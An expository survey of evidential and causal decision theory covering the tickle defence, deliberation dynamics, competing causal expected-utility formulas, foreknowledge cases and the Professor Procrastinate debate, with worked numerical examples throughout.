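Eells could reply that someone who abstains because she has calculated V isn't lapsing, so her abstaining is no evidence about the gene. But she would have to be sure that the calculation made her abstain, and Paul Horwich objected that she may not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an agent can know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing the mechanism that produces it, and may doubt that she chooses by maximizing expected utility. She could then learn something new about the mechanism from her choice.

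Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong a desire is until they act on it. Such people can face a Newcomb problem, and it makes sense to ask what they should do.

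U favours smoking by 10 in both populations, whatever the agent thinks about her own reliability. Gallow likewise notes, in *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, that whether someone can predict a choice matters to evidential decision theorists but not to causal ones. V recommends smoking only to agents who trust themselves. An evidentialist may not mind this, since evidence about oneself is still evidence, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that smoking is plainly rational here.

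### Deliberation with feedback

Eells answered objections like Horwich's with a dynamic version of the defence. The agent calculates V, begins to lean towards an option, treats this leaning as new information, and recalculates, repeating this until her credences and inclinations settle. Eells argued that by then her credence in the gene would no longer depend on her act. Jeffrey had a similar idea that did not require a common cause. On his view, an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not on those she started with.

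Skyrms modeled this process and found that the agent could get stuck. He assumed that her credence in an option rises while that option has the higher V, and that the gap in V closes as she becomes certain of what she will do, whichever option that is.

The smoking example shows how she gets stuck. Let p be her credence that she will smoke. It starts at 0.25, because her credence in the gene is 0.2 and 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.75 · 0.1 = 0.2. Suppose that the gap is (32/15) · p · (1 − p), which is 0.4 at the start and shrinks to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Abstaining has the higher V at first, so p falls. When p reaches 1/16, the gap is 0.125 and the options have the same V. If p fell any further, smoking would have the higher V and p would rise again. Deliberation therefore stops there, with the agent about 94% sure that she will abstain. She would have become certain of smoking only if p had started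 above 15/16.

Eells replied that agents also feel some urgency to decide, which keeps them from remaining undecided. Huttegger objects that haste and procrastination are not part of an agent's preferences, so a theory that relies on them is no longer evidential decision theory. He adds that it isn't clear why urgency would push the agent towards the causal answer rather than away from it.

His own model keeps Skyrms's rule that credence moves towards the option with the higher V, but changes the assumption about the gap. The two conditional credences move towards each other for as long as the agent deliberates, however sure or unsure she is of what she will do, and once they are equal they stay equal. He makes this change because learning about one's own attitudes differs from making up one's mind. An agent who finds two options equally good can go on learning about herself, whereas in Skyrms's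 model she stops.

Suppose the gap in the smoking case halves with each round of thought, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The advantage of smoking in V goes from −22 to −6, 2 and 6. At first the agent leans towards abstaining, but after two rounds she starts to lean towards smoking, and she ends up certain that she will smoke. Huttegger shows that the same thing happens in Newcomb's problem, where the agent may lean towards one box for a while but finally takes both. The exact speeds don't matter, and the gap only has to shrink enough to reverse the agent's leaning.

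### Hidden influences on the choice

The model assumes that deliberation tells the agent enough about herself to close the gap, or nearly close it. Huttegger doesn't think it always will. An agent can deliberate in circles and learn nothing, or may reasonably believe that the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. The agent in the last column of the table is in a similar position. No amount of examining her beliefs and desires will show her whether the gene is affecting her response to the craving.

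Huttegger says an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she considers correct. If she expects to act with integrity, her attitudes already contain all the evidence her act could supply, and the two theories agree in Newcomb's problem. The theories can still conflict if she expects something else to influence her choice, and so does not expect to be fully effective as an agent. Huttegger's claim is weaker than that of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that a person's present choice is never evidence about the past for that person at that time.

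Lewis's partly rational people are agents of this kind. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory also makes heavy demands, since its users need credences about all the relevant causal relationships. In his view, we should compare the best version of each theory, and whether people can meet their demands is a separate question. He also cites Stalnaker's remark that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs, which makes the required self-knowledge less demanding than it sounds.

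This defends the comparison of ideal agents, but someone who knows that she sometimes lapses still has to decide whether to smoke, and maximizing V and maximizing U still lead to different choices. Huttegger points out that causal decision theory does not remove her difficulty either. If she follows U, she may choose correctly, but only while believing that something besides her reasons helps determine her choice.

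### When closing the gap is not enough

Sobel argued that even if deliberation always removed the correlation between act and state, V could still recommend the wrong act. In the smoking case and in Newcomb's problem, one option is better in every state, so the agent need not know which state is true to choose it. Sobel's example has no such option.

Someone in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. They believe that the word "POPCORN" flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. They also believe that they are very suggestible and will go to the lobby if and only if the signal makes them. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Sobel ranks the outcomes without giving numbers, but suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0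 if there is none. Let the credence in popcorn be 0.05 overall, 0.95 conditional on going and 0.01 conditional on staying. Then V is 9 for going and −0.02 for staying, while U is −9 for going and −0.1 for staying.

As the agent deliberates by V, they become more confident that they will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. By the end they are nearly sure of both, so the act no longer adds any evidence, and they go. Sobel considers this a mistake, because the agent had good reason to think that the popcorn had sold out. A defender of Eells could say that V and U agree by the end, since U calculated with the final credences also favours going. But the agent reached those credences by taking their inclination to go as evidence of a flashing word, when that inclination came from calculating V.

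Khan helps to explain the difference by proving that, in Huttegger's model, any process that closes the gap leads to the same act in problems with the structure of Newcomb's. In some problems where neither option dominates, the act depends on how the gap closes. The same is true in the popcorn case. With the utilities above, going is better only if the credence in popcorn is above 5/11, or about 0.45. The agent therefore goes if the two conditional credences meet halfway, at 0.48, but stays if they meet at the original credence of 0.05.

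The difference between evidence and influence can also matter when the agent has nothing to choose. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) argues that ideal followers of V and U would hope for different things in some cases about other people, and that this matters if a theory of rational choice should fit into a theory of rational desire. Suppose the gene story is true and a woman wonders whether her brother smokes. She doesn't know what cravings he has, so nothing screens off his smoking from the gene. V implies that she should hope he abstains, whereas U implies that she should hope he smokes, since he would enjoy it and it would do him no harm.

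## A coin toss and a crystal ball: where the causal formulas differ

In Newcomb's problem and the smoking case, every version of causal expected utility ranks the options the same way. The versions differ in how they handle chance. For an ordinary coin toss the differences are mostly technical, but if the agent has reliable news about how the coin will land, two causal formulas can recommend opposite acts.

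### A coin that nobody tosses

Stalnaker's formula weights each state by the agent's credence that the state would hold if they did the act. Suppose a coin stays in the agent's pocket. If coin tosses are a matter of chance, there may be no fact about whether the coin would have landed heads or tails if tossed. An agent who thinks that neither conditional is true has credence 0 in both, so the weights add up to 0 instead of 1.

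Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where the formula goes wrong. A bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so anyone who takes it loses $99 or $100. If neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, the formula multiplies both losses by 0. The bet then has an expected utility of 0, the same as refusing it, so taking it is permissible. The result also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If the agent counts their total wealth of $1,000 instead of gains and losses, refusing is worth 1,000 while betting is still worth 0.

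The formula needs a credence for each half of "it would land heads or it would land tails", so it doesn't help to insist, following Stalnaker, that the whole sentence is true even if neither half is.

Weights that add up to less than 1 can also come from the wrong kind of conditional. Sobel often used one that is true only if the state already holds and would continue to hold given the act, or if the act would cause it. Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, objects that one act hardly ever causes a whole possible world, since most of the world's history came earlier. If so, the weights for an act add up only to the agent's credence that they will do it. Someone who is 90% sure of taking 50 cents rather than a dollar would then value the 50 cents at 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45 and the dollar at 0.1 · 1 = 0.1. Schwarz considers this absurd and doubts that Sobel intended it.

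### Averaging over what the agent cannot influence

Skyrms avoided conditionals by separating the factors that the agent cannot influence from those that the agent may influence. Let each K be a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and let each C be a possible result of the act. The K-expectation of an act A is

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · [Σ Cr(C | K & A) · u(C & K & A)],

where the inner sum runs over the results and the outer sum over the Ks.

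Consider a bet that wins 10 if a coin lands heads and loses 6 if it lands tails. The coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each. The bias is outside the agent's influence, so it supplies two Ks. If the bias is 0.8, the bet is worth 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 6 = 6.8 on average, and if it is 0.2, the bet is worth 0.2 · 10 − 0.8 · 6 = −2.8. Then

U(bet) = 0.5 · 6.8 + 0.5 · (−2.8) = 2.

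Refusing is worth 0, so the agent should bet. The calculation uses the probability of heads under each bias and doesn't need a fact about how the coin would land.

*A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) derives the K-expectation from Jeffrey's formula. Jeffrey's formula can also be written as a sum over the Ks, with each K weighted by Cr(K | A). Skyrms's formula uses Cr(K) instead, so the two agree whenever the act is no evidence about K. Suppose instead that someone has predicted whether the agent will bet, and usually gives bettors the coin that favours tails. The agent's credence in the 0.8 bias is still 0.5 overall, but only 0.1 conditional on betting. V(bet) is then 0.1 · 6.8 + 0.9 · (−2.8) = −1.84, while U(bet) is still 2.

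An agent may also be unsure what they can influence. Armendt explains that the rival causal hypotheses then become part of the Ks. If the gene story is true, smoking has a U of −16 and abstaining a U of −26. Suppose that, on a rival hypothesis, there is no such gene and smoking itself raises the probability of cancer from 0.1 to 0.5. Smoking would then have a U of 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining a U of −10. If q is the agent's credence in the rival hypothesis, smoking is better by 10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q. The agent should smoke only if q is below 0.25.

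Eells objected that this method is too demanding because agents must work out which factors are outside their influence and relevant to the outcome. Armendt replies that the right Ks depend only on the agent's beliefs and preferences, and that we can identify them from the preferences. His theory uses conditional preferences, which are preferences for one thing supposing another is true. For example, people care much more about having medical insurance, supposing they are in hospital, than about being in hospital, supposing they are insured, although both concern the same combination of facts. Armendt gives conditions on such preferences that are sufficient for a set of Ks to be suitable.

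Lewis's formula averages over dependency hypotheses, which are full statements of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the present options:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · V(A & K).

For the biased coin, one dependency hypothesis is "if I bet, the chance of heads would be 0.8, and if I refuse, I will neither win nor lose". V(A & K) is the average utility given both the act and the hypothesis, so it plays the same role as Skyrms's inner sum, and betting is again worth 2. Lewis kept conditionals, but his are about the chance of an outcome instead of the outcome itself. He could therefore accept that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, as long as there is a fact about what its chance of heads would have been.

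### Chances and imaging

Sobel's general formula starts from possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things might be. Let T(w, A, v) be the chance, in world w, that world v would result if the agent did A. As Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, presents it, Sobel's formula is

U(A) = Σ Cr(w) · [Σ T(w, A, v) · u(v)],

where the inner sum runs over the worlds v that might result. It gives the value of the act if w is the actual world, and the outer sum averages these values by the agent's credence in each w.

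James Joyce's version describes a similar calculation in terms of imaging, a way of changing credences. Imaging on an act A moves the credence of each world in which the agent doesn't do A to nearby worlds in which the agent does. Causal relations determine which worlds count as nearby. The expected utility of A is the average utility of all worlds, weighted by the new credences, Cr^A.

Suppose that the agent tosses the biased coin only if they bet, and that their credence in betting is 0.4. Imaging on betting has this effect:

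| World | Credence | Imaged on betting |
|---|---|---|
| Bet, bias 0.8, heads | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Bet, bias 0.8, tails | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Bet, bias 0.2, heads | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Bet, bias 0.2, tails | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Refuse, bias 0.8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Refuse, bias 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |

The 0.30 probability of refusing with a bias of 0.8 moves to worlds with the same bias, 0.24 to heads and 0.06 to tails. The total probability of heads is 0.5, so betting is worth 2, as before.

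Here the agent would get the same figures by conditioning on betting, which means dividing the first four numbers by 0.4. In Newcomb's problem the two methods give different results. Conditioning on one-boxing discards the worlds in which the agent takes both boxes, and in most of those the opaque box is empty. Imaging moves the credence of those empty-box worlds to worlds in which the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty.

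Joyce also allowed for cases in which there is no fact even about what chance a state would have. In those cases, he required only that the imaged credence be at least as high as the agent's expectation of the chance the state would have, and no higher than 1 minus the agent's expectation of the chance its negation would have.

In an appendix, Gallow proves that these formulas agree under certain conditions. Roughly, Stalnaker's agrees with Lewis's if each act would make one of the states certain and the states settle everything the agent cares about. The formulas of Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce agree if there is always a fact about what chance each outcome would have, and both imaging and the agent's credences follow these chances. The condition on credences comes from Lewis's Principal Principle: someone who is sure that a coin has a 0.8 chance of landing heads should have a credence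 of 0.8 in heads, unless they have evidence about the result that bypasses the chance, such as a report from a reliable seer.

### Partitions that hide the effects of an act

An act's expected utility is partition invariant if it comes out the same whichever partition of states one uses. The simple formula

U(A) = Σ Cr(S) · u(A & S)

does not have this property. Lewis pointed out that it makes all options equal if each state consists of worlds with the same utility.

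Suppose an agent must bet on one of two coins. Either bet wins 10 on heads and loses 6 on tails, but the first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second only 10%. If the states are "I win" and "I lose", and the agent's credence in winning is p, the formula gives both bets a value of 10p − 6(1 − p). But the bet on the first coin is worth 8.4 on average, and the bet on the second is worth −4.4. With these states, the formula misses the difference because it uses the same p for both bets, even though the choice of coin affects the chance of winning.

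Lewis avoided this by allowing only partitions of dependency hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a formula that also works for other partitions is better, since two accurate descriptions of one problem should not lead to different choices. It describes three ways to get such a formula, each of which replaces the utility of the conjunction of the act and the state.

Sobel began with whole worlds, the finest possible states, and looked for coarser calculations that give the same result. He proved that any partition works if we replace u(A & S) with the utility of A given S, which accounts for what A would cause in the worlds where S holds. In the coin example, the worlds in which the agent wins include some in which they are about to win with the second coin. In those worlds, a bet on the first coin would still have been worth 8.4, not 10.

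Joyce took both the weights and the utilities from the imaged credences:

U(A) = Σ Cr^A(S) · V^A(S).

V^A(S) is the average utility of the worlds in S, weighted by their imaged credences. After imaging on the first bet, the agent's credence in winning is 0.9, so the formula gives 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−6) = 8.4.

Weirich's remedy relies on a difference in how people suppose acts and states. Someone thinking about a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri can ask what would happen if they made the bet, given that the capital is in fact St. Louis. They suppose the bet as something they might do, and the location of the capital as something they might find out. Weirich therefore uses the utility of the outcome that A would produce if S obtains. With the plain weights Cr(S), his formula gives the same value for all partitions whose states are probabilistically independent of the act. A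 longer version with causal probabilities removes that restriction.

Savage's formula favoured one box in Newcomb's problem when the states were "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". An invariant formula also avoids this result. If p is the credence that the million is there, the causal weight of "right" is p for taking one box and 1 − p for taking both. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p. Two-boxing is worth 1,000(1 − p) + 1,001,000p, or 1,000,000p + 1,000, as it was with the other pair of states.

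### Centred chances

Suppose someone refuses a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" now seems certain, although the chance of winning was only 50%. Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, credits this observation to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Refusing the bet didn't affect the toss, so we keep the result the same when we imagine accepting it.

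Rabinowicz proposes calculating causal expected utility with centred chances, which take such results into account. If the agent does the act, the centred chance of an outcome is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent doesn't do the act, the centred chance is the outcome's ordinary chance conditional on the act and everything that happens independently of the act.

His example has two coins, with chances of heads of 1/2 and 1/3. The agent can bet that they will land the same way. Somebody will toss the first coin either way, but the second only if the agent bets. The ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/2. If the agent refuses and the first coin lands heads, the agent would have won only if the second coin had landed heads too, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3.

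In 1982 Sobel had suggested a simpler rule, which uses the actual result if the agent does the act and the ordinary chance if not. Rabinowicz objected that this gives the wrong figure for Morgenbesser's bettor, who refused the bet but would certainly have won. He later tried to define the centred chance as the value that the ordinary chance settles at in the long run, once everything relevant has happened. Staffan Angere found a counterexample. A fair coin tossed forever could land tails every time. The centred chance of at least one head should then be 0, but the ordinary chance is 1 at every moment. Rabinowicz admits he has no answer, but thinks the idea is clear enough to use.

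Centred chances do not fit Lewis's formula. Suppose a dependency hypothesis K gave heads a centred chance of 0.8 if the agent bets. K could not be true in any world where the agent bets, because the centred chance of heads there is 1 or 0. But calculating V(A & K) requires worlds where the act A and the hypothesis K are both true.

In everyday cases this hardly matters. Someone offered a bet on a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 that the centred chance of heads is 1 and a credence of 0.5 that it is 0, so the average is 0.5, the same as the ordinary chance.

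### News from the future

Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that future events have caused. It could come from a time traveller or a crystal ball. He doesn't claim that such things exist, only that an agent could have reason to take the possibility seriously.

In one of his cases, someone is about to toss a fair coin. A bet on heads costs $50 and pays $150 if it wins, so the bettor gains $100 or loses $50. A reliable seer reports that the coin will land tails. The bettor should clearly refuse, but if the formula uses the ordinary chance of heads, the bet's value is 0.5 · 100 − 0.5 · 50 = 25, whatever the seer reports.

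Sobel's simple rule does little better. Let c be the agent's credence that they will bet. The bet loses 50 in worlds where they bet, but the rule gives it an average value of 25 in worlds where they don't. Its overall value is therefore −50c + 25(1 − c) = 25 − 75c, so an agent who is fairly sure of refusing would have reason to accept. Rabinowicz's centred chances give −50 in both cases, because the coin lands tails whether or not the agent bets. Gallow also gets −50, by holding fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice when the agent supposes choosing differently.

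Other philosophers, including Jack Spencer, hold that the seer's report changes the chance of tails, so that it is no longer 50% for someone who knows tails is coming. On this view, the formula with ordinary chances also gives the right answer. Gallow prefers to leave the chance at 50% and say that the agent should be more than 50% confident of tails.

The choice is harder if it affects the event that the seer has foretold. In a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, Lewis described someone who can spend everything they own on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly improve their chance of surviving, but a trustworthy seer has told them that they will survive, without saying whether they will have bought it. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether it was rational to buy the armour. He didn't think the appeal of saving the money was just the same reasoning that leads people to take one box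 in Newcomb's problem.

Rabinowicz supposed that surviving is worth 100 and losing the money costs 10, with chances of survival of 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. The formulas then give these values after the seer's report:

| Formula | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's V | 90 | 100 |
| Lewis's, if it applies | 90 | 100 |
| Sobel's, with ordinary chances | 56.7 | 33.3 |
| Centred chances, credence in buying 0.2 | 63.3 | 86.7 |
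| Centred chances, credence in buying 0.8 | 83.3 | 46.7 |

Lewis's formula uses the agent's credences given the act and the dependency hypothesis, so survival is certain either way and the armour is a waste. Lewis did not want to apply his formula to such cases. With ordinary chances, the report has no effect and the agent should buy. With centred chances, the answer depends on what the agent expects to do. An agent who will buy the armour would have had only a 1/3 chance without it, whereas one who won't buy it will survive anyway. Buying is better if the agent's credence that they will buy is above 13/30, or about 0.43.

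The report changes this credence, because survivors are more likely to have bought armour. An agent who starts with a credence of 0.3 in buying raises it to 0.46 on learning that they will survive, and buying has the higher expected utility.

### Choices as interventions

Some philosophers calculate causal expected utility from causal graphs. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that an agent should treat each option as an intervention, which sets the act from outside and overrides its usual causes. The formula can take the form

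U(A) = Σ Cr(S | do(A)) · u(A, S),

where "do(A)" means that an intervention makes the agent do A. To find the new probabilities, one removes the arrows that lead into the act and leaves the rest of the graph alone.

In the smoking case, 20% of people have the gene, 62.5% of carriers smoke, and 90% of carriers get cancer. The probability that someone carries the gene, smokes and gets cancer is 0.2 · 0.625 · 0.9. An intervention to smoke replaces 0.625 with 1, which gives 0.18. The same step for people without the gene gives 0.8 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of cancer is then 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, the same figure that U used for both options.

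According to Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, this approach attracted people because the agent can follow the evidentialist's advice to choose whatever is evidence for the best outcome and still smoke, since an intervention to smoke is no evidence of the gene. Meek and Glymour concluded that evidential and causal decision theorists share a rule for choosing and disagree only about whether a choice is an intervention.

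Gallow proves that the intervention formula gives the same expected utility as imaging with ordinary chances, as long as the agent has no foreknowledge. Once a seer has told the agent about the future, it matters whether the agent updates on this news before or after supposing the act. In the orthodox causal theory, the agent updates first and then images on the act, whereas in Christopher Hitchcock's 2016 version, the agent supposes the intervention first and then updates.

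Gallow compares the causal formulas in a case with two Christmas gifts, one for the agent and one for the agent's sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent must put a sticker on one of the gifts, which has no effect on who gets which. A seer reports that the gift with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Getting the toy is worth 1 and getting the coal 0, and before the report all four combinations of toy and sticker placement were equally likely.

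On the orthodox method, the agent first takes the seer's report into account. This leaves two possibilities, each with a credence of 0.5: either the agent's gift has both the toy and the sticker, or the sister's gift does. Supposing that the sticker is on the other gift doesn't move the toy, so each choice is worth 0.5. On Hitchcock's method, the agent first supposes putting the sticker on their own gift, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either gift. They then conclude from the seer's report that the toy is in their own gift, so this choice is worth 1. By the same reasoning, putting the sticker on the sister's gift is worth 0.

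Hitchcock's method can also make it worthwhile to damage one's own house. In a case that Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random, and a crystal ball shows the agent that their front door will be lying on the ground tomorrow. The agent could kick it down now. Suppose that kicking it lowers utility by 1, a burglary lowers it by 100, and only the agent or the burglar could break the door. If the agent supposes that they kick the door and then updates on what the crystal ball shows, the kick explains the broken door. The probability of a burglary is then only 0.001, so kicking is worth −1.1. If they suppose that they don't kick it, the burglar must have broken it, so not kicking is worth −100.

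Stern thinks that a causal theory should not recommend the kick, because kicking a door has no effect on which house the burglar chooses. He therefore treats what the seer has foretold, F, as an intervention too, and uses Cr(S | do(A), do(F)). Under this formula, something from outside knocks the door down whatever the agent and the burglar do, so the probability of a burglary is 0.001 whether or not the agent kicks. Kicking is worth −1.1 and not kicking is worth −0.1.

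The orthodox method gives the same advice without a new rule. After seeing the crystal ball, the agent has some credence b that the burglar will come. Since kicking doesn't affect the burglar, kicking is worth −1 − 100b and not kicking is worth −100b. Kicking is therefore worse by 1, whatever b is.

### Gallow's defence of the orthodox theory

Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory, as long as the theory uses the right suppositions about what would happen. His test is to imagine a friend who watches the choice and sees more than the agent does.

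Suppose the sister values the toy at $100 and would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. On Hitchcock's method, she should pay. A friend who can see inside both gifts knows that the payment changes nothing, whichever gift holds the toy. Gallow concludes that the sticker seems useful only because it controls what the sister can reasonably believe.

An evidentialist can answer that the sister cannot see inside the gifts, and that if the seer is right, nobody who puts the sticker on her own gift gets the coal. This repeats the dispute about Newcomb's problem, so the friend's view is unlikely to settle it. The case is more damaging to Meek and Glymour's diagnosis. Even if putting the sticker on her own gift is an intervention, it is evidence that she will get the toy but does not cause her to get it. V and U therefore conflict, and the two camps must disagree about how to choose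 as well as about what a choice is.

The same test supports centred chances where the agent does affect what the seer has predicted. Suppose the agent must toss either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If the agent tosses the black coin, they win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. There is no bet on the white coin. A seer reports that whichever coin the agent tosses will land tails.

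If the agent tosses the white coin, the report was about that coin, and the black one would still have had a two-thirds chance of heads, so tossing it would have been worth 2/3 · 90 − 1/3 · 90 = $30. If the agent tosses the black coin, the agent loses $90. When the agent's credence that it will toss the black coin is c, the U of tossing that coin is −90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c, while the white coin is worth 0. The black coin is better only if c is below 0.25, so an agent who becomes sure of either choice will think the other one better, and a friend who knew which coin the agent was going to toss would agree.

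In the armour case, the friend would instead approve of whatever the agent did. An agent who buys the armour has probably saved their own life, and one who doesn't has kept their savings and survives anyway. Gallow accepts these judgments about what each act achieves, but he thinks it is a defect of causal decision theory that its advice depends on what the agent expects to choose. He defends himself by arguing that the defect is not new, since it also appears in Death in Damascus, where a man tries to avoid Death and nobody has foreknowledge.

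Stern's rule avoids this dependence by holding the news fixed for every option, but the news may be true only because of what the agent is going to do. In one of Stern's examples, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and a seer tells the agent that their lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the agent may as well smoke. Gallow adds that nothing except smoking is likely to blacken anyone's lungs. If the pleasure of smoking is worth 10, cancer costs 100, and blackened lungs lead to cancer half the time, then on Stern's rule smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50. On the orthodox formula, abstaining is worth 0 because it would keep the agent's lungs clear. The seer's report is strong evidence that the agent will smoke, but smoking would still be the cause of the damage.

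Gallow's objection is even clearer with money. An agent can take either $1 or $100, and a seer reports that in ten minutes they will be $100 richer. If the agent holds this fixed while supposing that they take the $1, they still end up $100 richer, so Stern's rule permits taking the $1. The rule needs some restriction to exclude news that reveals the agent's choice, which Stern did not design it to handle.

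Gallow compares this mistake with a familiar excuse. In his example, he has an important meeting but knows he will sleep in. He could tell himself that staying in bed isn't irrational, because the meeting is his only reason to get up and he is going to miss it anyway. But the only reason he knows he will miss it is that he knows he will stay in bed, and if he got up, he would no longer know that he will miss it.

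## The unreliable reviewer: a present choice that depends on a later one

An agent can't excuse staying in bed by predicting that they will stay there, but a prediction about a later choice is harder to dismiss because they can't make that choice yet. Philosophers have mostly discussed such predictions using the case of Professor Procrastinate, who must decide whether to agree to review a book when he may never write the review.

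Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case well known in 1986, and Chung (2019) retells it in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*. The professor is the best person to review the book, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and the book would never get a review, which is the worst outcome. Declining falls in between.

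### How the two formulas come to disagree

Suppose, for illustration, that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. Once the reviewer has accepted, writing is the better option, so by folding back, accepting is worth 10 and he should accept.

Now drop the assumption of rational future choice. Suppose that whether he writes depends largely on whether he is conscientious, and that he isn't sure if he is. If he accepts, the probability that he will write is 0.9 if he has this trait and 0.1 if he lacks it. His credence that he has it is 0.3. Conscientious people accept more reviews than others do, so his credence in the trait is 0.6 conditional on accepting, although accepting makes nobody more conscientious. Then

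V(accept) = 0.6 · 0.9 · 10 + 0.4 · 0.1 · 10 = 5.8

U(accept) = 0.3 · 0.9 · 10 + 0.7 · 0.1 · 10 = 3.4.

Declining is worth 5 on both formulas. The professor should therefore accept if he maximizes V and decline if he maximizes U.

The difference between the two values of accepting is

V(accept) − U(accept) = (0.6 − 0.3) · (0.9 − 0.1) · 10 = 2.4.

These three factors are how far accepting raises his credence in the trait, how far the trait raises the probability of writing, and how much better it is to write than not. If he were certain to write with or without the trait, the second factor would be 0 and accepting would have a value of 10 under both formulas. So an agent who assumes he will choose rationally later can ignore the difference between V and U in this case. Without that assumption, the later choice is uncertain and depends partly on a hidden trait, and the expected utility principle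 has to specify which credence in the trait to use.

Imagine 1,000 professors who fit these figures. Of the 250 who accept, 150 are conscientious and 145 (58%) write the review. Of the 750 who decline, 150 are conscientious and 195 (26%) would have written the review if they had accepted. V uses 58%, because the professor will be one of the accepters if he accepts. U uses the rate for the whole group, 34% (340 out of 1,000), because he doesn't know his own character and accepting would not change it.

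An evidentialist can point out that those who accept do better on average than those who decline, by 5.8 to 5. The causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that more of the accepters were conscientious to begin with. But this reply is weaker here, because neither option dominates the other. Accepting is better for a conscientious professor (9 against 5), and declining is better for any other (5 against 1). The case for declining therefore depends on the professor's present credence that he is conscientious, and accepting has the higher U if that credence is above 0.5.

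### Later choices as events in the sum

The same method works for any choice that depends on a later one. Let A be a present option, and let each B be a choice, or a series of choices, that the agent might make afterwards. Let each K be a full specification of the relevant facts outside the agent's influence, including facts about character. Then

V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) · [Σ Cr(B | K & A) · u(A, B, K)]

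U(A) = Σ Cr(K) · [Σ Cr(B | K & A) · u(A, B, K)],

where the inner sums run over the later choices and the outer sums over the Ks. The formula for U is Skyrms's K-expectation with the later choices among the possible results of the act. Folding back is the special case in which Cr(B | K & A) is 1 for the best later choice and 0 for every other.

The Ks must include whatever makes the present act a sign of the later one. If the professor left out conscientiousness, he could only weight writing by Cr(write | accept), which is 0.58, and U(accept) would be 5.8. He would then be treating evidence about his character as though it were an effect of accepting. This requirement is hard to meet in practice for people who know that their acts reveal something about them but can't say what.

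Decision analysts, who advise on practical choices, have also argued about later acts. The 1978 article *Heresy in Decision Analysis* objects to the common practice of treating one later act as certain once the analyst has modelled what the agent will know. It argues that this practice has seriously damaged much applied work, and that simpler "acts-as-events" models have succeeded in many real decisions. An analyst who uses such a model still has to choose between evidential and causal weights.

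### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers have instead debated whether the professor may treat his own predictable failure as a reason to decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main positions. Actualists judge an act by what would happen if the agent did it, including what the agent would freely do next. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do an act if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform over a whole life.

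The debate usually assumes that there is a fact about what the professor would do. If he would not write the review, then according to actualism he should decline, since 5 is better than 0. According to possibilism he should accept, because he can write the review and accepting is the first step. Holly Smith's *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976), an early source of actualism, suggested that the moral status of future acts may affect that of present ones. Smith published the original version of the professor's story in 1978.

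A disadvantage of possibilism is that a professor who follows its advice to accept will bring about the worst outcome. A possibilist can answer that the professor ought to accept and write the review, and that it is his own fault if he only accepts. Others may even be right to advise him to decline, if what they should advise can differ from what he ought to do.

Actualism seems too lenient, because it lets people escape a duty by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter tried to avoid this result by accepting two obligations: the professor ought to say no, and he also ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, which seems to refute their view. They reply, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes, so if he did say yes and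 write, he would have had no obligation to say no.

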